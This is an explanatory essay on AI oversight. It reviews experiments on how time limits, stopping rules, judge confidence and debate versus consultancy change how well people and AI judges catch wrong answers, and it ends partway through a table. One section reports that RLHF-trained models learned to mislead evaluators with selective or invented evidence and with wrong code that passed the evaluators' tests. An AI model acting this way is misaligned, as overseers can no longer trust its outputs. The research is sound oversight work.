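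Satisfaction of search could matter when most AI answers are right, because a reviewer who has found one mistake may assume that a second is unlikely, even though errors can share a cause, as when a model misreads a request and makes several mistakes in the same answer. The harm from stopping early also depends on the reviewer's job. One serious flaw is enough to reject an answer, so missing a second does not change the verdict. But if the reviewer corrects the first flaw and approves the answer, the second remains in it.

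McAleese and colleagues found that programmers wrote shorter reviews than AI critics and caught fewer bugs. This would fit satisfaction of search, but the programmers may have written less for other reasons, so applying the idea to AI review remains an inference.

The low-prevalence effect could matter even more as AI systems improve. Suppose a judge accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones, which corresponds to a *d′* of about 2. When half the answers are wrong, this balance minimizes total mistakes. When only one in ten is wrong, a judge with the same *d′* makes the fewest mistakes by demanding stronger evidence before rejecting an answer. Under the standard bell-curve model, that judge would accept 98% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones.

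| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Undetected errors among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% | 8% |
| 10% | 54% | 2% | 5% |

The last column is the *escape rate*, the share of all reviewed items that still contain an undetected error. It falls because the AI makes fewer errors, even though the judge now misses more than half of them. This policy makes sense if wrongly rejecting a good answer is as harmful as accepting a bad one. If accepting a bad answer is nine times as harmful, the judge should return to the original balance and accept only 16% of the wrong answers. The idea that people reviewing AI work shift their standards in this way is also an inference from visual search. They may also miss rare errors because they stop looking sooner when they seldom find anything.

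Time pressure can make searching worse, though researchers disagree about how. El Iskandarani and Riggs (2026), in *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior*, had people look for objects in a virtual living room. Under a time limit, people were less accurate, took longer to first look at the target, and then spent less time checking that it was the right object. An earlier X-ray study by McCarley, which El Iskandarani and Riggs describe, found that hurried searchers scanned images more sparsely but recognised targets just as well once they looked at them.

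Highlighting suspicious passages could help a reviewer who never looks at the error, but it would do less for one who reads the error without checking it. Motivation may also help. El Iskandarani and Riggs found that rewards improved accuracy, particularly under time pressure. They also cite a study of two-target searches in which payment eliminated a decline in accuracy, while time limits alone had no effect. Their own experiment could not test satisfaction of search or the low-prevalence effect because every scene contained exactly one target.

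### When stopping early is the best policy

Satisficing can leave people no worse off than a more thorough search. In Reader and Payne's second experiment, giving readers an outline of each text led many more of them to compare the texts before choosing, but they learned no more. Wilkinson and colleagues found that students given 15 minutes to read scored as well on a test as those who read for an average of 31 minutes, although the researchers suspect the test did not capture everything the students could have learned.

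When looking further takes time and effort, taking the first acceptable option can be the best policy. Suppose a buyer rates houses from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and subtracts two points for the time and effort of each viewing. If the buyer accepts the first house above 80, they will view five houses on average and end up with one worth about 90, or 80 after subtracting 10 points for the viewings. Holding out for a house above 95 would raise the average to 97.5 but take about 20 viewings, leaving 57.5. Accepting anything above 50 would leave 71. A cut-off of 80 gives the highest average result after subtracting for viewings.

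The buyer in this example can see what each house is worth, but a judge sees only how convincing an answer looks, and a dishonest expert can make it look more convincing. Suppose every seller could make a poor house look like an 85. A buyer with a cut-off of 80 would accept the first house, which would be worth 50 on average, and would be left with 48 after paying for the viewing. Raising the cut-off to just above 85 would bring the result back to about 79, but the buyer would need six or seven viewings on average instead of one. If sellers could make any house look perfect, no number of viewings would help, and the buyer would need a better way to inspect the houses.

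## Did more minutes help judges in experiments with a fixed time limit?

The best-known oversight experiments with a time limit gave every judge in the main comparison the same limit and varied what the judges could see. Their main comparisons therefore didn't include the simplest test of whether judges are short of time, which is to give some judges longer than others and compare their accuracy. Most of their evidence about time comes from pilot studies and from records of how long judges chose to take.

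### Ninety seconds with a story

Parrish and colleagues published the earliest of these experiments, which involved no AI systems, in April 2022. They hired 14 freelance writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for one of two answers to each question, and the answer they defended was wrong about half the time. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long, with one to three quotations from the story of up to 250 characters each. When a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, so writers had good reason to make the wrong answers persuasive.

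The 194 judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They had 90 seconds per question and worked under three conditions in turn, never seeing the same question twice. In one condition they had only the story. In another they also had the quotations picked by both writers, and could click on each one to jump to its place in the story. In the third they had the story, the quotations and the arguments.

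| What the judge saw | Median time taken | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 69 seconds | 68.0% |
| Story and quotations | 54 seconds | 73.3% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 57 seconds | 71.7% |

The percentages cover about half the questions. In these, hurried readers had chosen the wrong option, and people who read the whole story had judged it the best wrong answer. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the remaining questions.

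Quotations made judges faster and more accurate. They raised the evidence rate in the speed-accuracy curve because judges no longer had to search 5,000 words for the relevant lines. The arguments had no measurable effect beyond that of the quotations.

Judges may have given the arguments very little time. Two arguments of the maximum length total about 170 words and take about 40 seconds to read at an ordinary pace, yet the median time with arguments was only three seconds longer than without them. Judges must have skimmed the arguments, skipped them, or read them instead of the story. Of 91 judges surveyed afterwards, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them, some after finding them misleading. Those who reported reading the arguments were no more accurate than those who reported ignoring them.

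Judges also slightly preferred longer arguments. Compared with judges who saw only the story, they chose an argument's answer about 1.2 percentage points more often for every ten extra words in the argument and 4.2 points more often for each additional quotation. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so in this experiment the preference mostly added noise. It would do more harm in AI training, where a system rewarded for winning verdicts could learn to write longer arguments with more quotations, whether or not its answer was right.

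### Would a longer limit have helped?

Before the main experiment, a smaller group of workers judged the arguments under different time limits. In the first round, they all had 60 seconds. Several said this was too little time to read the arguments, so Parrish and colleagues allowed 90 seconds for half the questions in the second round. In the third round, they allowed 90 seconds for half the questions and 120 for the rest. Accuracy hardly changed, and judges were, if anything, slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90. Longer limits helped most when judges had only the story. Parrish and colleagues concluded that a lack of reading time probably did not explain why the arguments failed to help.

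The pilot is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the 60-second and 120-second limits never ran in the same round. Judges had more practice by the later rounds, which would have made the longer limits look better. Writers had also received feedback on which arguments worked, and this may have made wrong answers harder to reject in later rounds. These effects may not be small compared with that of an extra half-minute. In the main experiment, workers' accuracy rose by about four points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. The pilot judges had also qualified by doing well on timed questions, which would tend to exclude people who needed longer.

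The range of time limits was also narrow. Raising the limit from 60 to 120 seconds lets someone read about 240 more words, roughly 5% of a typical story. Pang and colleagues' untimed readers did far better than any group of judges in this experiment, so the judges had plenty of room to improve. The pilot suggests that one extra minute made little difference, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of 20 extra minutes.

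The pay in the main experiment gave judges a reason to hurry regardless of the time limit. They earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents for each correct answer. Suppose a judge could get 70% right by spending one minute on each question, or 80% right by spending two. The second minute would raise average pay per question from 43 to 47 cents, but it would cut hourly earnings from $25.80 to $14.10. A judge who stopped after one minute to earn more per hour would not use the extra time a longer limit allowed.

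A time limit can make people hurry even when they don't reach it, as it did in Gonthier's puzzle experiment. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that judges may have rushed as much with 120 seconds as with 60. Separating the two explanations would require a group with no time limit, or paying judges enough for correct answers to make taking longer worthwhile.

Workers who took longer on average were no more accurate than faster workers. Each worker chose their own pace, so this does not show that extra time is useless.

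*Interrupting the Chain* (2026) found the opposite pattern in self-chosen times, though its data have the same weakness. People judged whether pieces of content were true and whether an AI had written them. Answers that took more than 34 seconds were right about truth 74.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for faster answers, and right about origin 56.4% of the time, compared with 47.8%. The paper treats the difference as exploratory because each person contributed several answers.

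*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports a larger difference. Its annotators, who looked for mistakes in machine translations, spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each segment and marked 4.66 errors in it. Annotators in WMT, an annual evaluation of translation systems, had spent 34 seconds and marked 0.65. However, the slower group was better qualified and followed a different procedure. The paper also tested better-qualified annotators in almost the same set-up as WMT's, and they took about two and a half minutes per segment and marked 3.34 errors. Expertise could therefore account for much of the difference, since experts may recognise more errors and have more to do once they notice a problem. The error counts also do not show how many of the marks were correct.

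### Five minutes and a rebuttal

The two arguments in the 90-second experiment did not include rebuttals, but a judge might need to see one side expose a weakness in the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (October 2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this by hiring writers to attack each of the original arguments.

Parrish and colleagues also based the new time limit on how long people took in a pilot. In it, 32 freelancers first read the quotations, with or without the arguments, and gave verdicts with no time limit and no access to the story. They then had up to five minutes with the story. Among the 16 most accurate freelancers, three-quarters of the first verdicts took no more than 101 seconds, and three-quarters of the verdicts with the story took no more than 195. These times add up to 296 seconds, so the limit for each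 verdict in the main experiment became five minutes.

The same 16 freelancers then judged the main experiment. They gave a verdict after each of two rounds of material, with up to five minutes and access to the story each time. Some questions came with arguments and counter-arguments, while others came only with the quotations. Judges could also abstain.

At first, the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile only for a judge who was less than about 60% sure. The judges were more confident than Parrish and colleagues expected, and some said in a survey that they disliked appearing indecisive. Parrish and colleagues then changed the bonuses to favour abstaining below about 75%. Abstaining now earned 20 cents, a fully confident right answer earned 45, and a fully confident wrong answer cost 55. A judge who was 75% sure could therefore expect 20 cents from either abstaining or answering with full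 confidence.

These were the results for the first of the two verdicts:

| Reward for abstaining | Material | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Weak | Story, quotations and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| Strong | Story and quotations | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Strong | Story, quotations and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |

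Arguments again did not help judges. When the reward for abstaining was weak, judges who read arguments were wrong slightly more often, and more often wrong with high confidence. When the reward was strong, the small gap in accuracy among the answers they gave disappeared. None of the differences in accuracy between the two kinds of material was statistically significant, and with 16 judges the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

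Without arguments, the stronger reward raised abstentions by 15 points but reduced wrong answers by only 3.4, so most of the additional abstentions replaced answers that would probably have been right. That could still be worthwhile if someone with time to read the whole story took over the abandoned questions. If nobody did, the judge would have given up about three correct verdicts to avoid each wrong one.

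The second verdict gives a rough indication of whether extra time helped, because judges returned to the same question with up to five more minutes. Without arguments and under the weak reward, 74.8% of verdicts were correct both times. Under the strong reward, correct verdicts rose from 63.3% to 66.7% while wrong ones stayed at 13.7%, because judges answered some questions on which they had first abstained. This pattern may be due to chance, and the judges also received new quotations along with the extra minutes.

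Some of the remaining mistakes may have had little to do with time. Members of the research team read four of the stories in full and found that some questions had one clearly correct answer and one false one, while others asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story. On the interpretive questions, both answers could be defended, but one was better or more complete. A judge who finished the story might still choose the weaker answer, and a skilled writer could support that answer with true points.

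Both experiments are early, and their null results do not settle whether debate works. More recently, Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after they read a debate between AI models. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single consultant produced no improvement. Accuracy started low because, by design, about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Each debater had three short turns, so a person could read a whole debate in about two and a half minutes. A short debate can therefore help some judges, at least when it corrects a misconception and they do not have to search a long story. Carro and colleagues did not compare different reading times.

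### Judging a model that has learned to win approval

The writers in the earlier experiments tried to persuade judges but had only a few rounds of feedback to learn from, and an AI system can receive far more. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested how well people could evaluate a model under a time limit, before and after the model's training on a reward meant to resemble human approval.

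On the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes with a QuALITY question, the passage, two possible answers, and the answer a model had chosen, with an argument for it. This setup resembles consultancy, except that the readers could not ask questions. On the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

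Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model. One learned from a predictor of people's ratings of answers and arguments, and the other from a predictor of which chatbot responses people generally prefer. For code, they had too few human ratings to build a predictor. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the coding model whenever its code passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched one another.

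| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | Wrong outputs accepted, after training | All mistaken verdicts, before training | All mistaken verdicts, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, predicted general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Code, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

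The first two columns of figures give the false positive rate on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Human approval rose by 6 to 14 points across the three set-ups, but the models' real accuracy barely changed. After training, the reading models defended wrong answers more consistently and gave evidence that looked better, though some of it was selective or invented. The programming model's wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests.

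Reduced effort by the evaluators cannot explain the change. Readers used their full three minutes before and after the model was trained. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

The experiment cannot show whether a longer limit would have helped, because the readers had no more time available and the programmers already used 93% of their maximum on average. Some errors look fixable with more time. A reader with half an hour could check each quotation against the passage, and a programmer could write more tests, perhaps closer to the dataset's average of 34 per problem. But more tests of the same simple kind might all pass, and a reader who has already accepted a subtle fallacy may not go back to it. On the reading task, evaluators also became more likely to accept a wrong answer with complete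 confidence, and people that confident would have had little reason to ask for more time.

With the first reading reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In the diffusion model, a judge whose evidence points the wrong way in most cases becomes less accurate by waiting, and that may have happened here. The evaluators may instead have run out of time to check the passage and fallen back on agreeing with a model that was often wrong, in which case a longer limit would have helped a lot. Wen and colleagues never varied the limit, so their results fit both explanations.

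Giving raters more time during training might not have prevented the problem. The ratings behind the first reading reward came from people who were told to do their best without a time limit, yet false positives rose by 24 points, about as much as with the general preferences. Those raters may have judged poorly, or the program that imitated them may have been flawed. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on actual correctness instead, the models misled evaluators far less often.

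The reading and programming models each had about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), which was small even in 2024. A stronger model would get more answers right, leaving judges fewer errors to miss, but it might also defend its remaining errors better. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

### Experiments that changed the clock

Newer experiments have varied people's time more directly, though on tasks other than judging a debate. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents of varying relevance and reliability and write an essay defending their decision. People in a pilot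 with no time limit took 20 minutes on average, midway between the two limits.

Zhi and colleagues also randomly assigned people to have a chatbot for the first third of the time, the final third, all of it or none. The essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents, and assessments of whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for errors and repetition.

| Access to the chatbot | Average score with 10 minutes | Average score with 30 minutes |
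|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

The benefit of more time clearly depended on when people had the chatbot. More time roughly doubled the score of people who worked alone and tripled the score of those who got the chatbot at the end, but it did much less for people who had the chatbot from the start. This looks like the crossing curves described earlier, where one way of working is ahead at a short deadline and another at a long one. However, the pairwise differences between the four groups at 30 minutes were not significant.

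Part of the gain probably came from having longer to write, since the score counts the points people wrote down. A true-or-false test on the documents avoids that problem. People without a chatbot scored 50.0% on it after 10 minutes and 57.9% after 30, a real but much smaller improvement. Zhi and colleagues describe random assignment only for chatbot access, and the longer task paid $8 instead of $4, so the two time groups may also have differed in other ways.

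Activity records suggest why the chatbot limited the value of extra time. With 30 minutes instead of 10, people who began without the chatbot added about two arguments that did not appear in any chatbot response they had received. People who began with the chatbot added almost none and consulted few additional documents while writing. An overseer who reads an AI's case first may likewise spend the remaining time elaborating on it, so a longer limit might need to be paired with a rule that the judge look at the evidence first.

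Very short time limits can make experts rely more on an AI's advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In each session, they judged half the images with a 10-second countdown and half without, in random order. Working alone, they were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. That difference was barely significant in a one-sided test for larger errors under time pressure, and time pressure had no significant effect across both sessions combined.

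The specialists did give the AI's advice more weight under the countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their average rose from 0.48 to 0.54. In each condition, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's mistaken one 19 times out of 280. Their estimates in those cases were further from the truth under time pressure, but 19 cases are too few to establish a difference.

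*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports similarly mixed results. People decided whether faces matched, saw a simulated recognition system's verdict, and could then change their answer. On trials where the system was wrong, accuracy fell as time pressure rose. But the wrong advice did not reduce accuracy significantly more under greater pressure, so people's initial answers already accounted for much of the drop. Only two trials at each level of pressure included a system error. In an earlier experiment, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), over-reliance on advice that arrived after a person's own decision increased only marginally under time pressure.

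A minimum time may be more useful than a generous maximum, because people often don't use all the time they are allowed. In an experiment from *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users whose trust in an AI rose above 8 out of 10 had to wait ten seconds after seeing its recommendation before they could answer. The pause reduced over-reliance and improved their final accuracy. It came when a trusting user would otherwise have accepted the advice at once, whereas Parrish and colleagues offered their extra 30 seconds to people who had often already decided.

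More time does not always help judges, even when they have to use it. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, an interrogator questions a person and a machine and then says which is the person. The original experiments allowed five minutes. In a replication, every conversation had to last 15 minutes, and interrogators exchanged nearly three times as many messages. They still picked out the machine only 44% of the time against one modern language model and 41% against another, no better than guessing. They succeeded 83% of the time against ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which shows that they were trying and could recognise a weak imitation. The replication recruited new participants and replaced one of the models, so it was not a randomised comparison of 5 minutes with 15. Still, the result is what one would expect if interrogators did not know which questions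 would expose the machine.

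## How much of a debate or consultancy does a judge need before deciding?

Experiments with a time limit show how well judges do under that limit, but they reveal little about how much of a debate or consultancy judges would choose to look at. Michael and colleagues let judges choose in an experiment published in November 2023. The judges could not read the story, and they had unlimited time to think about each round.

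The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges between February and August 2023. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument. They completed 413 sessions. In some sessions, GPT-4, a leading AI model at the time, replaced the human experts, but the judge was always a person.

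| Protocol | Sessions | Average rounds | Correct verdicts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 2.7 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 74% | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 3.8 | 78% | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 80% | −1.16 |

With human experts, judges were more accurate in debates than in consultancies and needed fewer rounds. The ten-point gap in accuracy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and it remained so after Michael and colleagues allowed for differences in skill between judges. But they added consultancy only in June, when participants already had a lot of practice with debates. With GPT-4 as the expert, accuracy did not differ detectably between the two protocols. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and defended wrong answers poorly, so those sessions are weak evidence about more persuasive systems.

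Human debates also revealed less of the story than consultancies did, 3.5% on average compared with 5.8%. Debates had a third fewer rounds but only a tenth less text, because two debaters wrote more per round than one consultant did. The average debate contained about 3,600 characters of argument and quotation, and the average consultancy about 4,000. A person could read either in about three minutes, so for an overseer whose time budget is measured in minutes, the main benefit of debate here was better verdicts.

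### What an opponent saves the judge

Consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters did together, yet judges learned less from them. Michael and colleagues suggest that a consultant has to rely on quotations because the judge has little reason to trust anything else. In a debate, a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent could have attacked it but didn't.

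Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and the opponent in a debate convincingly challenges 80% of false claims and 10% of true ones. If the opponent lets the claim stand, the odds that it is true are 90 to 20, a probability of 82%, and the judge can infer this without checking anything. If a weaker opponent challenges only 30% of false claims and still 10% of true ones, the odds are 90 to 70, and an unchallenged claim is 56% likely to be true. A consultant has no opponent, so the claim stays at 50% when nobody challenges it. The benefit of debate here therefore depends on the opponent's skill and on whether false claims are easy enough to refute. Theorists have studied the second condition separately.

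Michael and colleagues illustrate the difference with transcripts they chose for the contrast. The question was why a Russian spy called Pashkov sold small arms to two Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted scapegoats, and the wrong one was that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. After the opening statements of the debate, the judge was 70% confident in the wrong answer. The honest debater later quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car to incriminate them. After three rounds, the judge noted that the other side had contested none of this evidence, and finished 99% confident in the correct answer.

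In the consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the wrong answer for 11 rounds. The judge asked for evidence favouring the other side, a plot summary, and the first and last 500 characters of the story. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest and quoted the line where Pashkov pockets their invoice, but left out what he does with it. The judge suspected the consultant was hiding something but still chose the wrong answer, with 60% confidence.

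Across all the human consultancies, judges accepted the wrong answer in 40% of the sessions where the consultant defended it. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

Persistent questioning sometimes uncovers what a consultant has left out. In another story, convicts can shorten their sentences by letting doctors adapt their bodies for work on other planets. The consultant argued that the procedure's main benefit was superhuman powers. The judge kept asking for the text between passages the consultant had already quoted, and found the law that offered convicts the deal. Michael and colleagues describe this success as atypical. In their feedback sessions, participants advised judges to request passages by line number, and even to pick some at random.

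A judge could in principle remove the consultant's advantage entirely by asking for the whole story in pieces. At 500 quoted characters per round, an average story would take about 56 rounds. The judge would lose 2.8 points in round penalties, compared with only one point for a coin flip, so the evidence came too slowly for this to be worthwhile.

### What one more round is worth

The scoring rule, log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, gives an exact value to another round if the judge is *calibrated*, meaning that answers the judge holds with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Before the charge for rounds, a calibrated judge with confidence *p* in one of two answers can expect a score of −*H*(*p*), where

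*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

*H*(*p*) measures the judge's remaining uncertainty in bits. It is 1 at 50% confidence, 0.47 at 90% and 0 at 100%. Another round is therefore worth its 0.05-point penalty only if the judge expects it to remove more than 0.05 bits of uncertainty.

Calibrated judges cannot expect a round to raise their confidence on average, because they should already be that confident if they did. But a round can reduce their uncertainty on average by moving their confidence up or down. Suppose a judge at 90% expects the next round to raise that to 96% with probability 5/6 and lower it to 60% with probability 1/6. The average remaining uncertainty would fall from 0.47 to 0.36 bits, about twice the gain needed to justify the round's time. If the round would instead lead to 93% with probability 3/4 and 81% with probability 1/4, the gain would be only 0.02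 bits, and the judge should stop.

A round can't remove more uncertainty than the judge has. Once the judge's confidence reaches about 99.4%, that uncertainty, *H*(*p*), falls to 0.05, so even a round certain to reveal the answer is worth at most 0.05 points. Real rounds reveal less, so a calibrated judge should usually stop well before reaching that confidence.

The formula rewards accurate confidence as well as correct verdicts. In the example where confidence moves to 96% or 60%, the judge would choose the same answer either way, so the extra round would not make the verdict more accurate. An overseer who only has to accept or reject an answer should ask whether another round might change the decision. The more precise confidence would still be useful if uncertain cases went to a second reviewer.

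Michael and colleagues estimate that human debates gave judges an average of 0.09 bits of information per round, well above the penalty for each round. Human consultancies and both kinds of AI session gave 0.01 bits or less. Judges therefore requested the most rounds in the protocols where they learned the least from each one. This may be partly because judges who were learning nothing kept going in the hope of a breakthrough, while those who had heard a decisive argument stopped.

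Judges in human consultancy scored −1.24 on average, worse than the −1 they would have got by ending the session immediately at 50%. The penalty for rounds accounted for only about 0.20 of this, so they would have scored no better than −1 even without it.

Judges who were right 74% of the time could score so badly because the logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. Going from 50% to 95% confidence gains 0.93 points if the judge is right and loses 3.32 if the judge is wrong. A judge who always finished at 95% confidence would need to be right more than 78% of the time to beat the coin flip, even if rounds carried no penalty. Judges of human debates exceeded that accuracy, but judges of human consultancies did not.

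### Stopping too soon

Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded what had gone wrong. One verdict could have several causes, so the percentages overlap.

| What went wrong | Share of wrong verdicts in debate | Share of wrong verdicts in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
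| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest expert | 38% | 20% |
| The dishonest expert played to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| The honest expert left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |

There were only about two dozen wrong verdicts in each protocol, so the 25% represents roughly six debates.

A debate that ends after one round contains no rebuttals, because the debaters write their opening statements simultaneously. The judge cannot yet treat an unchallenged claim as more credible, since nobody has had a chance to challenge it. A judge who stops immediately after changing sides has a similar problem, because the side that just lost the judge's support gets no chance to respond.

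In one of the one-round debates, the question was whether a character felt torn about killing a man or had given himself over to cold logic. The honest debater quoted a line about a tear running down the character's cheek, but the judge moved to 70% confidence in cold logic and stopped, remarking that follow-up was unlikely. At 70% confidence, a judge has 0.88 bits of uncertainty, so even a 6% chance that the next round would settle the question would have justified the penalty for continuing.

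Overconfidence is one reason judges might stop early. In human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Suppose a judge reports 99% confidence on a set of questions but gets 88% of them right. The judge would expect learning the answer for certain to add 0.08 points per question, when it would actually add about 0.81 on average. Such a judge would turn down many useful rounds even while following the scoring rule sensibly.

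Another explanation, from Michael and colleagues, is that judging takes effort that the formula did not count. Letting the debaters decide when to stop worked no better. In a pilot that required both debaters to agree to stop, debates often ended too early because the honest debater overestimated how convincing the case already was.

The researchers propose requiring at least one more round after the opening statements and after any change of side. They also suggest rewarding correct verdicts more strongly. They tested neither remedy in this experiment.

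If the compulsory round had corrected every error that followed an early stop, accuracy in human debate would have risen from 84% to about 89%. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because some of those errors also had other causes and another round might lead some judges to abandon a correct answer. Michael and colleagues estimated the highest achievable accuracy at roughly 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers.

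The error analysis also covers only wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show how often judges were right after one round. If most one-round verdicts were correct, the rule would mainly give judges more to read, though only about a minute's worth for each extra round. The extra reading would be easiest to justify where a wrong verdict has serious consequences.

Reducing the points penalty for each round would probably achieve little. Even a round that fully reveals the answer stops being worthwhile once a judge is 99.4% confident. Halving the penalty to 0.025 points would raise that threshold only to about 99.75%, and the judge who stopped at 70% was far below both. Paying judges for accuracy seems more promising, since these judges' wages did not depend on it.

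### Three rounds for everyone

Fixing the number of rounds prevents judges from stopping too early, but wastes time on easy questions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues did this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (February 2024), with GPT-4 Turbo and other AI models as the experts. They again used QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. Every session had three rounds, and each debater could write up to 150 words per round, or a lone consultant up to 300, which limited transcripts to 900 words.

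In a study by Khan and colleagues, human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Debates and consultancies had the same number of rounds and the same word limit, so debate's advantage cannot have come from judges stopping at better moments. The researchers kept 21 of their 30 recruits, chosen for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations, so careless judges probably affected these results less than they would in ordinary use.

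The study's human judges spent over a thousand hours making 6,476 judgements, an average of at least nine minutes each. Reading 900 words takes about four minutes, so the judges probably spent much of their time thinking or questioning the experts.

Khan and colleagues found that judges who could comment and ask questions between rounds of a debate had the same accuracy as judges who only read a finished transcript. This surprised the researchers, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever remains unclear. In this setting, an overseer could have just read the transcript afterwards without losing accuracy.

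Khan and colleagues also tested whether additional effort helped an AI judge by having GPT-4 Turbo judge the same transcript several times and taking the majority verdict. Three votes raised accuracy on debates by four percentage points, and further votes added nothing. On consultancies, extra votes slightly reduced accuracy. This is probably because repeated judging cancels out some of a judge's random mistakes but cannot supply a quotation that a dishonest consultant has left out.

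GPT-4 Turbo was much more accurate when it saw only the experts' quotations than when it also saw their arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Parrish and colleagues' human judges had also done no better with arguments and quotations than with quotations alone. A shorter transcript may therefore help judges decide more accurately as well as more quickly, at least when a few lines from the text can settle the question. AI judges also favoured longer arguments even when those arguments were worse, which was one reason for the word limits.

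A judge's confidence can help decide which cases deserve more time. In a study by Khan and colleagues, human judges who had read a finished debate were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. Accuracy on the other 35% must have been roughly 77%. A supervisor could accept the confident verdicts and ask for more rounds, or a second judge, on the rest.

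### Confidence without new information

That approach depends on judges knowing when they are likely to be right. Experiments with 507 people, which Carro and colleagues published in October 2026, suggest that many don't. After three rounds of debate, people corrected a mistaken belief nearly five times as often as they abandoned a correct one. After consultancies of the same length, slightly more people abandoned a correct belief than corrected a mistaken one.

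Judges' confidence nevertheless rose more in consultancy than in debate. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after a consultancy and from 58 to 68 after a debate. Judges who stopped whenever they felt sure enough would tend to cut consultancies short without having learned anything from them.

In another part of the study, small groups of people who had each read a debate discussed it in a chat room for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. The discussion gave them more time and more opinions, but no new evidence from the debaters, and many of them may have been repeating what the others had already read.

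A high confidence threshold was also less useful than in the earlier work. Among people who had read a debate on the question they were answering, only 28% of judgements were made with a reported confidence of at least 85, and 75% of those were correct. Khan and colleagues' judges had weeks of practice, whereas these participants saw one debate each. An organisation that uses confidence to decide when a judge may stop would have to check the threshold on its own judges and questions.

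Among people who started with a mistaken view of the general topic, accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44% after three rounds, so most still chose the wrong answer. Everyone had the same number of rounds, so it is unclear whether a longer debate would have persuaded more of them. Carro and colleagues excluded participants who failed an attention check or finished very quickly, so the results may overstate how well hurried judges would do.

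### Checking a few claims

A judge who distrusts both debaters might do better to check some of their claims than to hear another round. In a small test in 2026, a researcher gave AI judges a limited number of such checks. The debates were about three invented continents, each with a page of history and politics that the debaters could read but the judge could not. After three rounds, the judge could ask a separate AI model that could read the page whether it supported, contradicted or did not address particular statements.

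The debaters were copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. The judge was either another copy or a much weaker model with 8 billion parameters. Both models were far behind the best systems of 2026. The table shows the share of debates in which the judge chose the dishonest side.

| Checks allowed | Errors by the stronger judge | Errors by the weaker judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
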